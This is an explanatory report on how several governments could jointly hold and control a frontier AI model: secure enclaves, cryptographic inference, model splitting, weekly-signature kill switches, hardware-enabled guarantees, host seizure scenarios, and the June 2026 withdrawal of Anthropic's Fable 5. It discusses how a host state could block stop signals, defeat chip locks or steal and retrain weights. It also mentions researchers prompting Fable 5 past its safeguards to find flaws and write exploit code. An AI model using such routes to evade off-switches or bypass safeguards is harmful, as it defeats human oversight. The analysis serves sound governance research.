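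In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) and Anthropic tried out an enclave that no party controlled alone. The aim was to let a government test a company's model without the company seeing the test questions or the government seeing the weights. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that both sides used public stand-ins, namely the small 2019 model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset. They rented an H100 enclave from Microsoft. A researcher wrote the test using dummy versions of the model and data, and both organizations reviewed and approved the code before the enclave received the real files.

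The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) gives a looser figure of under two hours for running the evaluation. Agreeing on the code took most of the effort, even though only two organizations and a trivial model were involved. Nine governments reviewing the software for a frontier model would need far longer, and would have to repeat the review after each update.

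The trial put no real secrets at risk, so it did not meet the central goal of protecting two organizations' actual confidential material, as OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges. A later pilot met that goal. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced in August that outside evaluators had tested a private Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on secret prompts. One set came from MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, and another from Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

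The two sides jointly controlled the computation, since neither could run code that the other hadn't approved. But Trask and colleagues describe several compromises. Google could not rewrite all of its software in open components in time, so the evaluators accepted some code that they couldn't inspect. Outsiders could not fully reproduce the enclave's operating system from its source code. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. Whichever party launches an enclave can switch it off without asking the other.

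The pilot also did not test whether an enclave can protect a model's weights from the party that houses the machine, which is the most important question for shared custody. Google owned the model and ran the data center, so the enclave had to hide the weights only from evaluators who never had access to the machine. The 2024 trial was closer to shared custody, since Microsoft hosted the enclave and owned neither the model nor the data, but it used GPT-2, which nobody had a reason to steal.

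### Trust in the chip makers

Researchers keep finding weaknesses in enclaves. *Attestable Audits* (2025) lists several kinds, including side channels, in which an attacker infers secrets from indirect signs such as timing, and active attacks on the protected area. Attestation lets the founders refuse to send shares to a machine whose software has a known flaw, but refusing can't undo a theft that happened before anyone knew of the flaw. A widely used model would run on many machines, and a thief who defeated the protection on one that held all the weights would have the complete model. A hostile government could spend months studying the machines on its territory.

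Even a flawless enclave depends on its manufacturer. Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave protects its users as long as the data center's operator and the chip maker don't collude against them. If the secret numbers in the chips leak, or the manufacturer mishandles the keys it uses to certify them, an attacker could pass off an unprotected machine as an enclave, and the founders would send their shares to it.

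Collusion of this kind is a remote worry for most commercial customers, but it is close to the main one for MacAskill's founders, who would divide the weights to guard against the United States. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, whose chips these trials used, are all American companies, so the US government could put pressure on both the manufacturer and the operator of any data center on American soil. Running the model only in other countries would put the operator under a different government from the manufacturer, but the founders would have to give up the American half of the computers.

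Multiparty computation lets several parties run a model without assembling readable weights anywhere, so they would not have to rely on a chip maker's promise. However, *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) gives reported times of hundreds of seconds per token for such cryptographic methods.

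## Running a model that no party holds whole

To avoid relying on enclaves, the founders could each keep a part of the model and never reassemble it, so that all of them would have to take part in running it. Cryptographic methods can do this while leaving each founder with numbers that mean nothing on their own, but they are far too slow for the strongest models. Faster methods give each founder a real piece of the model. These would deter a thief who couldn't afford to train a similar model, but they offer little protection against a large state.

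### Calculating with shares

A model's weights are numbers, so the founders could split every weight as they would split a key. In multiparty computation (MPC), they would then calculate with the shares and never recombine the weights. The simplest shares add up to the hidden number. Suppose Canada and Germany split a weight of 3 and an input of 5, again with arithmetic modulo 17. Canada's shares are random, and Germany's are the hidden numbers minus Canada's shares.

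| | Canada | Germany | Total (modulo 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of the weight | 12 | 8 | 3 |
| Shares of the input | 6 | 16 | 5 |
| Each country adds its two shares | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Each country multiplies its two shares | 4 | 9 | 13 |

Canada and Germany can each add their own shares without contacting each other, and the two results sum to 8, which is 3 + 5 (all sums here are modulo 17). If each country multiplies its own shares instead, the results sum to 13, but 3 × 5 is 15. The full product, (12 + 8) × (6 + 16), also includes 12 × 16 and 8 × 6, each of which requires a Canadian share and a German one.

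The usual solution uses random numbers that a dealer prepares in advance. The dealer gives the countries shares of two random numbers, say 9 and 2, and of their product, 18, which is 1 modulo 17. The countries then reveal two differences to each other: the weight minus the first random number (3 − 9, or 11 modulo 17) and the input minus the second (5 − 2 = 3). A country that doesn't know the random numbers learns nothing about the weight or the input from these differences. The product of the weight and the input is 1 + (11 × 2) + (3 × 9) + (11 × 3) = 83, or 15 modulo 17, and each country can calculate its share of that product from the two differences and the shares it already holds. The countries need new random numbers for every multiplication. They also have to trust the dealer, because anyone who knows the 9 can recover the weight from the first difference.

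Multiplication therefore requires the parties to exchange messages and use up single-use random numbers. Most of a language model's multiplications occur in large batches, so the parties can exchange the messages for a whole batch at once. The nonlinear steps in between are harder. One of them, softmax, turns a list of scores into proportions, which requires exponentials and a division. Others treat positive and negative numbers differently, but a party that holds only a share can't tell whether the hidden number is positive. To use the sign without revealing it, the parties must do further calculation, often over several rounds of messages. As Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) explain in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, these nonlinear steps take most of the time under cryptography, whereas multiplication takes most of it when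 a model runs normally.

### Calculating with encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets a single computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted result. The founders could encrypt the weights, split the decryption key among themselves and jointly decrypt each answer. They would have to make sure they were decrypting only answers, since the same key would also decrypt the weights.

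This removes most of the messages but requires much more computation. The scheme that researchers usually use for language models can only add, multiply and rearrange numbers, so programmers have to approximate softmax and similar steps with additions and multiplications. The computer also has to refresh an encrypted number after a limited number of multiplications in a row. One refresh took 11.5 milliseconds on eight NVIDIA H100 chips in *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026), and a model needs many of them.

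### How fast the cryptography is

*From Models to Services*, a November 2026 survey by Zhou, Luo and colleagues, still cites about five minutes per token for a model with 7 billion weights. That figure comes from PUMA, a three-party MPC system. Of the eight cryptographic systems in the survey, only PUMA and one other had run a model that large.

Newer systems are much faster. In *FuseFSS* (2026), Ma, Li and Schmid ran the 7-billion-weight model LLaMA-7B between two parties with one chip each. Processing an input of 16 tokens took 5.6 seconds, and an input of 64 tokens took 8.9 seconds. Each run used up 69 to 134 gigabytes of keys and random numbers, which is five to ten times the size of the model's file. If each further token took as much time and data as the 16-token input, an answer of 500 tokens would take about 46 minutes and use up more than 34 terabytes.

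Distance would add to this. For BERT-base, a much smaller language model, Ma and colleagues measured 1.1 seconds and projected that the time would rise to 9.9 seconds over a network with a 4-millisecond delay. Messages between Canada and Japan take many times longer than 4 milliseconds.

You et al. used homomorphic encryption to process a 128-token prompt with the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 in 21.6 seconds on eight workstation chips. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen et al., 2026) reports running the same model on a single H100.

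Shared custody is further away than these results suggest, because their main purpose is to hide a user's prompt from the company that runs the model. You et al. leave the weights unencrypted, and Ma et al. treat them as public unless they state otherwise. Custodians would need to hide the weights, and Das et al. note that multiplying by weights takes more resources when the weights are secret too.

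Das and colleagues compared 62 systems from 2022 to 2026 and found that the largest model any of them had run had 13 billion weights. The Alibaba model is eighteen times larger. For a model with 70 billion weights, they project minutes to hours of computing per token, plus terabytes of data for the initial setup. They also warn against reading speed records as a trend. Of 1,891 pairs of systems, they could directly compare only one, because the systems in the other pairs differed in things like what they kept secret, how accurate they were or which overheads they counted. For example, PUMA's five minutes and FuseFSS's six seconds were measured with different numbers of parties and on different hardware.

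### Nine founders who don't trust one another

Most MPC systems for neural networks support at most four parties, according to *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Their own system supports more, but they tested it on image-recognition networks. The system uses a form of Shamir's method, which hides a number in a curve, and this causes a problem for MacAskill's two-thirds rule.

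Multiplying two numbers hidden in curves produces a curve of higher degree. A threshold of six uses curves of degree five, meaning the highest power of x is x⁵. The product of two such curves has degree ten and takes 11 points to determine, but there are only nine founders. The highest threshold that works for nine is five, which would let the five founders that already share intelligence recover the weights on their own. Every multiplication would also need all nine founders, so one refusal would halt the model until the others split the weights again. Some other MPC methods stay secure even when most of the parties collude, but most are built for two parties.

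Most of the systems also assume that every party follows the procedure and only tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. Governments that fear one another would need protection against a party that sends false messages, and that protection takes considerably more computation and communication.

### Splitting the model by layers

In 2018, Martic, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind looked for a method that needed less computation. A neural network consists of layers, each of which takes the numbers produced by the layer before it and passes on its own results. Their paper, *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting*, proposed giving different layers to different parties, so that each would have to take part whenever anyone used or trained the model. Splitting by layers adds almost no computation, whereas they estimated at the time that a multiplication took more than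 24 times the normal amount with MPC and more than 1,000 times with homomorphic encryption.

Suppose Canada has the first layer and Germany has the rest. One step of training works like this:

1. Canada runs the training example through its layer and sends the results to Germany.
2. Germany runs them through the remaining layers and measures how far the output is from the target.
3. Germany works backward through its layers to calculate how to adjust its weights, and sends Canada the corresponding error signal.
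4. Canada uses this signal to adjust its own layer.

To use the model, they need only the forward part of this process. Either country can block both use and training by refusing to do its share.

Unlike a share of a key, though, a layer gives away part of the secret. If nine founders each had a ninth of a model's layers, eight of them would have eight-ninths of the model and could try to train a replacement for the rest. Martic and colleagues call this the model completion problem. They assume that the thief has all the training data and everything except the missing weights, and they define the hardness of the problem as

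hardness(α) = the lowest expected value of C′(ℓ_α) / C(ℓ_α) over all available retraining methods.

C is the number of steps the original training took to bring the model's error down to ℓ_α, and C′ is the number the thief needs. The value of α sets how good the copy has to be. At α = 1 the copy must match the original's best result, while at α = 0.8 it must make 80% of the original's improvement over an untrained model. If the original took 100,000 steps to reach ℓ_α and the thief takes 40,000, the hardness is 0.4. A hardness of 1 would mean the stolen layers saved the thief no training steps.

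Martic and colleagues trained several networks, erased one part of each and retrained it. Two of the networks, AlexNet and ResNet50, classified photographs from the ImageNet collection. The others learned by trial and error to play Atari games or to act in the 3D environments of DeepMind Lab. Both image networks needed about 40% of the original training to recover fully. Partial recovery often took much less training, especially for ResNet50.

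The game-playing networks were harder to complete. Erasing a layer made them play badly, so they had to rediscover the situations they could learn from. One of them, Rainbow, recovered much more easily when it kept its stored record of past play. A founder who kept the training records would have a similar advantage.

The size of a missing part had little effect on how hard it was to replace. The type of layer and its place in the network mattered more. In one Atari network, the early layers were often the hardest to replace, although early layers in these networks can have hundreds of times fewer weights than later ones. Martic and colleagues also compared larger and smaller versions of AlexNet, about a factor of ten apart in number of weights, and found no significant difference in difficulty. Founders who divided a model into files of equal size could therefore leave some files much easier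 to replace than others.

The 40% figure is weak evidence for security because it is only an upper limit on how hard recovery is. Martic and colleagues tried only four ways of retraining and expected that much faster ones exist. ResNet50 recovered partially with so little effort probably because it has skip connections, which carry numbers past a layer unchanged and so spread what the network has learned across many layers. Today's language models have them too. But a founder missing several layers would probably find the task harder than it was in these tests.

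Cost would also do little to stop a state. For the Alibaba model, 40% of the original training compute would be about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations, based on Epoch AI's estimate. A government that could afford that could probably afford to train the whole model.

The founders holding the pieces on either side of a missing one would also have seen its inputs and outputs. If they had saved these records, they could train a replacement to imitate the missing piece, which may be much faster than starting from the training data. Martic and colleagues mention access to such records as an open question. Das and colleagues report severe attacks in 2026 on schemes that split or scramble models without cryptography, including one that recovered weights the defenders had shuffled.

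### Pieces that stop fitting together

The newest method comes from Pluralis, a company that wants people to train large models together over the internet. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, by its founder Alexander Long (2024), proposed giving participants shares in the model in exchange for contributing computers. The shares would be worthless if a participant could take the model and run it more cheaply elsewhere. Long therefore wanted models that no group could extract with less computation than training them from scratch would take.

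Each computer in such a network holds one stage of the model, a group of consecutive layers, and several computers hold the same stage. An attacker with a few computers could leave and rejoin under new names until it had collected every stage. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage et al., 2026) tries to prevent this by constantly changing the stages, so that stages collected at different times don't fit together.

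For example, suppose one stage ends by multiplying by a weight of 3 and the next begins by multiplying by a weight of 4, so that together they multiply by 12. The computers pick a random number, say 2, then multiply the first weight by it and divide the second by it. The weights become 6 and 2, which still multiply to 12. A little later they repeat this with 5, which gives 30 and 0.4. An attacker who took the 6 from the first stage and later the 0.4 from the second would have weights that multiply to 2.4 instead of 12.

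In a real model, the weights at the boundary form tables of numbers, V and U, and a random invertible table T takes the place of the 2 and the 5:

V → VT and U → T⁻¹U

The product stays the same, because T and T⁻¹ cancel. The computers delete T after each change. For the Llama model with 1 billion weights, T has about 4 million entries, so an attacker can't guess it. Skip connections help because they tie each stage to the boundaries on both sides. An attacker needs every stage from within three consecutive changes, and new computers must wait for two changes before joining.

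Long and colleagues made 10,000 such changes to models with 0.5 and 1 billion weights, and the quality of the models' predictions barely changed. They calculate that making one change every 30 seconds adds about 3% to the response time and 10% to memory use. They also trained versions of GPT-2 this way, with results almost identical to those of ordinary training. The changes added 1.6% to the training time.

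In a test of theft, an attacker received every layer of a 1-billion-weight Llama model, each from a different moment. The assembled model predicted text about as badly as an untrained one. Retraining it to a moderate standard took at least 60% as many tokens as training from scratch, and reaching a higher standard took about 80%. This is stronger protection than model splitting gave, but falls short of Long's goal of 100%. The tests ran on single machines, with no real network and no attempts to spy on the hardware.

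Another attack could take much less effort. For a given input, the numbers passing between two stages change only because of the random tables, so an attacker who sees the same input pass at two different times can calculate how to convert one piece to fit the other. Long and colleagues consider this impractical because the same input is very unlikely to recur by chance. But a participant who is also a customer could send the same prompts twice on purpose, and a few thousand tokens might be enough for a model of this size. Long and colleagues suggest checking for unusual numbers between stages, but repeated ordinary prompts wouldn't produce any.

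### When one state hosts half the computers

All of this assumes that an attacker controls a small fraction of the computers, which Long and colleagues put at between 0.001% and 1%. MacAskill's draft treaty would put half of the computers on American soil. The American share depends on who can gain access to a machine rather than who owns it, so a German-owned computer in Texas would count toward it.

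Long and colleagues give a formula for the chance of collecting every stage within three consecutive changes:

[1 − (1 − p)^(3R)]^S

Here p is the attacker's share of the computers, S is the number of stages and R is the number of copies of each stage. The table applies the formula to a network with ten stages, three copies of each and a change every 30 seconds.

| Attacker's share of the computers | Chance within three changes | Over a longer time |
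|---|---|---|
| 1% | One in 43 billion | One in 40,000 over a year |
| 10% | 0.7% | Success after about an hour, on average |
| 50% | 98% | Almost certain within minutes |

More stages would not help much against a host with half the computers. With 100 stages, its chance of collecting every stage within three changes would still be 82%. The formula assumes that computers keep moving between stages at random. If they stayed where they were, the host would have a 26% chance of holding all ten stages from the start, in pieces that already fit together.

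Unlike the members of an anonymous internet network, the founders know who everyone is, so they could assign the stages by country and make sure that no American machine ever ran the other countries' stages. The United States would then always have half the model, in matching pieces, and the random changes would only stop it from adding pieces stolen at another time. Security would again depend on how hard it is to retrain the missing half, which neither Martic and colleagues nor Long and colleagues tested on a large language model.

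### What each founder could refuse

These methods also differ in how many founders have to agree before anyone can use the model.

| Method | What one founder can read | Refusals that block a use | Largest language model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiparty computation | Nothing useful | One, in the nine-party version above | 13 billion weights |
| Homomorphic encryption with a split key | Nothing useful | Four of nine, with a threshold of six | 8 billion weights, unencrypted |
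| Model splitting | Its own layers | One | None |
| Unextractable Protocol Models | Its current stage | Everyone with a copy of some stage | 1 billion weights |

Model splitting gives each of the nine founders a veto. If each has the 10% chance of refusing assumed earlier, at least one would block a given use 61% of the time. Keeping copies of a stage in several countries would reduce that risk, but each copy would give another country a piece of the model.

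A founder that can refuse to run the model may still not know what it is being used for. With cryptography, the parties can calculate an answer without seeing the question. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this could make misuse harder to prevent, and suggest controlling access and checking the final outputs. In a split model, founders in the middle of the chain receive only lists of numbers. The founders could veto particular uses only if they showed one another the prompts or let a body they all trusted read them.

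Long designed protocol learning to keep working when participants leave, so no single participant has a veto. He calls this the "No-Off Problem" because nobody can halt a collectively trained model alone. He argues that such networks would still be safer overall than today's companies because they would be more transparent and give more people a say. Long and colleagues concede that if nobody can extract a model, nobody can inspect or disable it either, which could help people run harmful services without fear of a shutdown.

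## Giving several parties the power to stop the computers

The founders could instead leave the model whole and share control of the computers that run it. This would avoid slow cryptography and provide the off switch that Long's networks lack. But it would protect less, because turning off a data center doesn't affect a copy of the weights that someone has already taken elsewhere.

The founders could choose between a consent rule, which lets the computers run only while every founder agrees, and a stop rule, which lets them run until any founder orders a halt. Under either rule, one founder can shut the model down. But when no message arrives, the computers go off under a consent rule and stay on under a stop rule.

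| Situation | Consent rule | Stop rule |
|---|---|---|
| A founder defects and seizes the computers on its territory | They stop when the last consent expires | They keep running if that founder blocks the stop order |
| Someone forces a founder to go along with misuse | Any other founder can refuse consent | Any other founder can order a stop |
| Someone prevents a founder from communicating | The computers stop | They keep running unless another founder stops them |
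| A founder wrongly believes the model is dangerous | It can halt the model for everyone | It can halt the model for everyone |

A stop rule also has to specify who may restart the computers. If the host state can restart them alone, it can end any stop whenever it chooses. Requiring every founder to agree would let any one of them keep the computers off indefinitely.

### A switch for every leader

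In his plan for Forethought, MacAskill doesn't specify how the founding leaders' kill switches would work or whether one leader could act alone, though the natural reading is that one could. Presumably a leader would send a coded order, and equipment in the data center would check it and cut the power.

If the United States took over the data centers, however, it would control the cables and could disconnect the equipment. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) notes that a chip's owner controls what information reaches it and can therefore block any stop signal. The paper argues that the only reliable remote off switch is a permission that expires unless someone renews it.

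That turns MacAskill's stop rule into a consent rule, because any one of nine founders can stop the computers only if the computers require all nine signatures to keep running.

MacAskill suspects that the US government might not accept the switches. He mentions a milder variant, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy those chips. A founder that left in protest could then shrink the project but not stop it.

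### Weekly signatures for every chip

In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed putting a small trusted chip in all industrial AI hardware worldwide. The hardware would run only if it received signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. Buterin would prefer to make people legally liable for the harm their AI does, and would require the chips only if liability proved too weak.

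A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Each week, the three bodies would sign a statement that AI hardware may keep running, and every trusted chip would check the signatures. If one body withheld its signature, all the hardware would stop within a week. Each chip would presumably need a reliable clock, or its owner could reuse an old signature.

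The same signatures would work on every device, so the bodies couldn't switch off one country's hardware and spare another's. Buterin considers this a strength, because governments tend to exempt their own armed forces from safety laws. To stop the bodies from secretly providing signatures to a favored party, the trusted chip could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a shared public record that is very hard to alter.

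He wants to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency. He calls the scheme a stopgap because a task that needs a supercomputer today may run on a laptop in five years.

The scheme fits shared custody of a single model less well. If the United States seized the project's data centers, the other founders could stop the computers there only by persuading one of the bodies to stop industrial AI everywhere, including in their own countries. The founders could limit the scheme to the project's hardware, but then someone could run a stolen copy of the model on any other machine.

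### Rules inside the hardware

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, could enforce more detailed rules. Petrie and colleagues would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, through which all data and instructions would pass. The owner alone could set the rules, or a quorum of states could. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a basic version for states, which they call approvers:

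1. During assembly, the manufacturer stores the approvers' public keys, which are used to check their signatures, in the guarantee processor.
2. The approvers agree on a set of rules, and every one of them signs it. A rule might allow a certain model to run only with certain safeguards.
3. The guarantee processor checks the signatures, installs the rules and blocks any computation that breaks them.
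4. The rules expire after, say, three months. If the approvers haven't signed new ones by then, the device locks.
5. If someone breaks into the enclosure, sensors trigger the deletion of its secret keys. They could also trigger the destruction of the AI chip with a surge of voltage or a small charge of nanothermite, which burns extremely hot.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building the off-switch into the AI chip itself. Thousands of tiny circuits, called security blocks, would each perform a simple but essential task, such as routing data. Each block would generate a random number and send it to the holders of the signing keys, who would return a license valid only for that number. The license would let the block do a limited amount of work. When that ran out, the block would stop and the chip would fail. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of an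 NVIDIA H100.

Because each license works on only one block, the signers could cut off a seized data center and keep the others running. That would suit MacAskill's founders better than Buterin's all-or-nothing signatures. But it would also let a coalition with enough keys switch off a rival's computers, which Buterin wanted to rule out.

### What exists so far

None of these systems is in use. MacAskill mentions his switches in one line of a plan, Buterin describes his scheme in a few paragraphs of an essay, and Petrie's security blocks are a proposed design. FlexHEGs are a little further along. According to the forum post *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, developers demonstrated an early prototype in November 2024, and flexHEG projects received about $4 million that month. But the technology was not ready to deploy, and no flexHEG project was active at the time of the post.

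The nearest commercial step is much more modest, because it checks where chips are without giving anyone the power to stop them. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia will require certain overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips.

A bill in the US Congress would give the US government, but not its allies, the power to shut down AI models. The Department of Homeland Security could order companies to slow or shut down models that cost at least $100 million to train, with fines of up to $20 million a day, according to *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026).

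### Old chips and determined hosts

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that chips with built-in guarantees would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace ordinary ones at the frontier of AI development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. Nobody can build these guarantees into existing chips. Engineers could attach separate parts to some machines sooner, or change the chips' firmware (their low-level software) to require regular authorization. But an attacker with physical access can sometimes defeat firmware protection by disturbing the voltage just as the chip checks a signature.

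Until the old chips are gone, a host state that had copied the weights could run them on ordinary hardware. Asad and Grunseid ran a model about the size of Alibaba's on only four chips, although serving a whole country would take far more.

A host might be able to defeat new chips too. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably break the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. Petrie designed his security blocks mainly to stop a secret private project with a billion dollars, and treats defending against a state with physical access as more ambitious. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives a more pessimistic forecast, in which on-chip mechanisms will have irreparable flaws unless governments and companies make a major effort, which might include replacing millions of chips.

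These protections are probably better at limiting how widely a host can run the model than at keeping the weights secret. Engineers might have to defeat the locks on thousands of chips one by one to bring a seized data center back into service, which would give the other founders time to respond. But Aarne and Petrie point out that breaking one device might be enough to steal the model.

### False alarms and blackmail

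Tamper sensors will sometimes go off by mistake. If this disabled one chip in a thousand each year, a data center with 100,000 chips would lose about a hundred a year, which its operator could replace. A missing signature would be more disruptive because it could stop every machine.

Suppose each signer has a 1% chance of failing to sign in any given week, whether because of a mistaken fear, a political dispute or a broken safe. With Buterin's three signers, the chance of at least one stoppage in a year would be 79%. With nine founders who all had to sign, it would be 99%. If only six of the nine had to sign, the chance would fall to about 0.006%, assuming the failures were independent, but stopping the computers on purpose would then take four founders.

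A founder could also threaten to withhold its signature unless the others gave it money, technology or a concession on something unrelated. Aarne and Petrie describe a worse case, in which a state finds a way around the locks on its own chips and then refuses to sign, so that everyone else's computers stop while its own keep running.

Their remedy is to let a smaller group, such as a majority, extend the existing rules when the approvers can't all agree on new ones. A state that can reliably stop the computers on its own can also blackmail the others by threatening to do so, and the remedy removes both powers. Among MacAskill's nine founders, the five that already share intelligence are a majority, so they could keep the computers running over the objections of the other four.

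Some might want the veto anyway. Aarne and Petrie suggest that countries behind in AI could use it to make the leaders slow down or share their technology, and that one could justify the veto by pointing to the danger AI development poses to everyone.

### Hospitals and armies

The more people depend on a model, the more harm a shutdown does. If hospitals used the model to read scans and plan treatment, a shutdown over a dispute between governments could endanger patients in countries that had no part in the dispute. The founders might then hesitate to use the switch even when they had good reason to.

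One answer is to stop research but keep essential services going. Aarne and Petrie suggest applying the veto to chips used to develop AI, while chips that serve users fall back on a fixed set of basic rules. Those rules might always allow small groups of chips to run, along with models the states had already approved. A hospital, for example, could keep using an approved model during a dispute. But the states could not reliably withdraw their approval if they later found the model dangerous, and loopholes in the basic rules would be hard to close.

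Longer licenses would also make accidental stoppages rarer. Petrie suggests licenses valid for days, so that operators would have time to restore a broken connection or deliver new licenses by satellite or on a storage device. But a host that seized the computers could also keep running them until the licenses expired.

Shared custody is harder to apply to armies, because a country that relied on the shared model in a war would be giving every other founder a say in whether it could fight. Its generals would probably insist on a separate model, outside shared custody, that nobody else could switch off.

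### The two keys to the Thor missiles

In February 1958, Britain and the United States agreed that any launch of the Thor nuclear missiles based in eastern England would be a joint decision. The United States supplied sixty of the missiles, which could reach the western Soviet Union. British crews ran them, and the Americans kept ownership and custody of the warheads. The arrangement lasted until 1963.

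A Royal Air Force officer's key launched the missile, and a US Air Force officer's key armed the warhead. With only their own key, the British could at most have fired a missile that wouldn't cause a nuclear explosion, and the Americans could at most have armed a warhead on a missile that stayed on the ground.

Britain could therefore use its key to stop the United States from firing these sixty missiles, but not from attacking with other nuclear weapons. Britain had no key for the American bombers based on its territory, only an understanding that their use in an emergency would be a joint decision. It also could not use its key to make the United States fire the missiles.

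The two governments never had to settle a disagreement over whether to launch, so the keys were never tested in the hardest case. Britain also had its own hydrogen bombs and little reason to steal American ones. Still, Washington worried that allied forces could too easily take over the American weapons stationed among them. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered coded locks for nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces, so that having a weapon would not be enough to use it. Petrie's security blocks apply the same idea to AI chips.

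A Thor crew needed both keys for a single launch, whereas a model's custodians would have to keep renewing their consent while the model ran. The Thor missiles also stood in Britain, the weaker ally, which made its veto easier to enforce. Under MacAskill's plan, half the computers would be in the country that the kill switches are meant to restrain.

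## Where the data centers stand and whether the host could seize them

A government can enter a building on its own territory without anyone's permission. If it hosts the computers that run a jointly held model, it can seize the building, the chips and the power supply, and give orders to the staff, most of whom would probably be its own citizens. But it gets the model only if it can read the weights when it arrives.

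The host can seize a model that runs on ordinary servers. Copying the Alibaba model's 470-gigabyte file over a 10-gigabit connection takes a little over six minutes, so the theft could be over before any other founder heard about it. Enclaves would make this much harder. Suppose the founders use them, require six of nine key shares to open the model, and have the software erase the key every week unless they send their shares again.

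### Three ways to place the computers

If all the computers are in one country, a seizure might go like this:

1. On a Friday evening, the government gives the operator a secret order or posts police at the gates. It tells the staff to keep working and say nothing to anyone abroad.
2. It takes over the site's outside connections and blocks any stop orders from the other founders.
3. The enclaves still have the key, for up to a week. Government agencies can use the model in any way the approved software allows.
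4. Engineers spend the same week attacking the enclaves. They need to succeed on only one machine that holds all the weights.
5. If they fail, the software erases the key and the model stops. The government still has the chips, the staff, the encrypted file and its own share of the key, but it needs five more shares.

Without those shares, the government can't run or alter the model, but it can train a replacement. A well-run NVIDIA H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A million of them could finish a training run of 10²⁷ operations, the threshold in MacAskill's draft treaty, in 29 days. The staff would already have the data and know which methods work. Rules built into the chips could prevent this, but nobody sells such chips yet.

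MacAskill's plan for Forethought puts half the computers in the United States, partly because electricity is generally cheaper there and easier to expand than in the other likely founding countries. If the US government seized its half, the same five steps would follow at the American sites. But the other eight founders would have two more shares than they need and could keep the model running on their own half. A third option is to give each founding country a ninth of the computers.

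| | All in one country | Half in the United States | A ninth in each founding country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips the host takes, out of a million | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 111,000 |
| Time to retrain the model on those chips | 29 days | 58 days | 260 days |
| Complete weights in the host's enclaves | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the founders split the model by layers |
| What the other founders have left | Enough shares to open the model, but no computers | Enough shares and half the computers | Enough shares and eight-ninths of the computers |

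The retraining times assume that the host has no other chips. This is roughly true of New Zealand but far from true of the United States, which had the equivalent of about 1.08 million top-end chips in October 2025, by the *Blueprint*'s count. Moving the project's computers abroad would therefore hardly slow the United States in training a replacement model.

Spreading the computers across several countries doesn't divide the model, because every site that runs it needs the complete weights in memory. It also gives more governments a chance to steal the weights. If each of nine hosts independently has a 5% chance of attempting a seizure, the chance that at least one will try is 37%. Dispersal therefore makes it much less likely that a seizure would leave the other founders without the model, but it does very little to keep the weights secret.

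### The June 2026 withdrawal

A host might not need police, because it can give orders to the company that runs the model, as the United States did in June 2026.

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for selected partners in cyberdefense. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case Fable wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) gives both sides' accounts of what followed. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too.

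The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required Anthropic to get a license before any export, reexport or transfer of either model, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). This covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company had less than ninety minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo. It couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the government had given no specific details of its concern.

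The legal basis was doubtful. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a power to control emerging technologies and a rule about exports that might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown points out that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that users see the model's answers but not its weights. The department might reply that people can train an imitation on those answers. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23.

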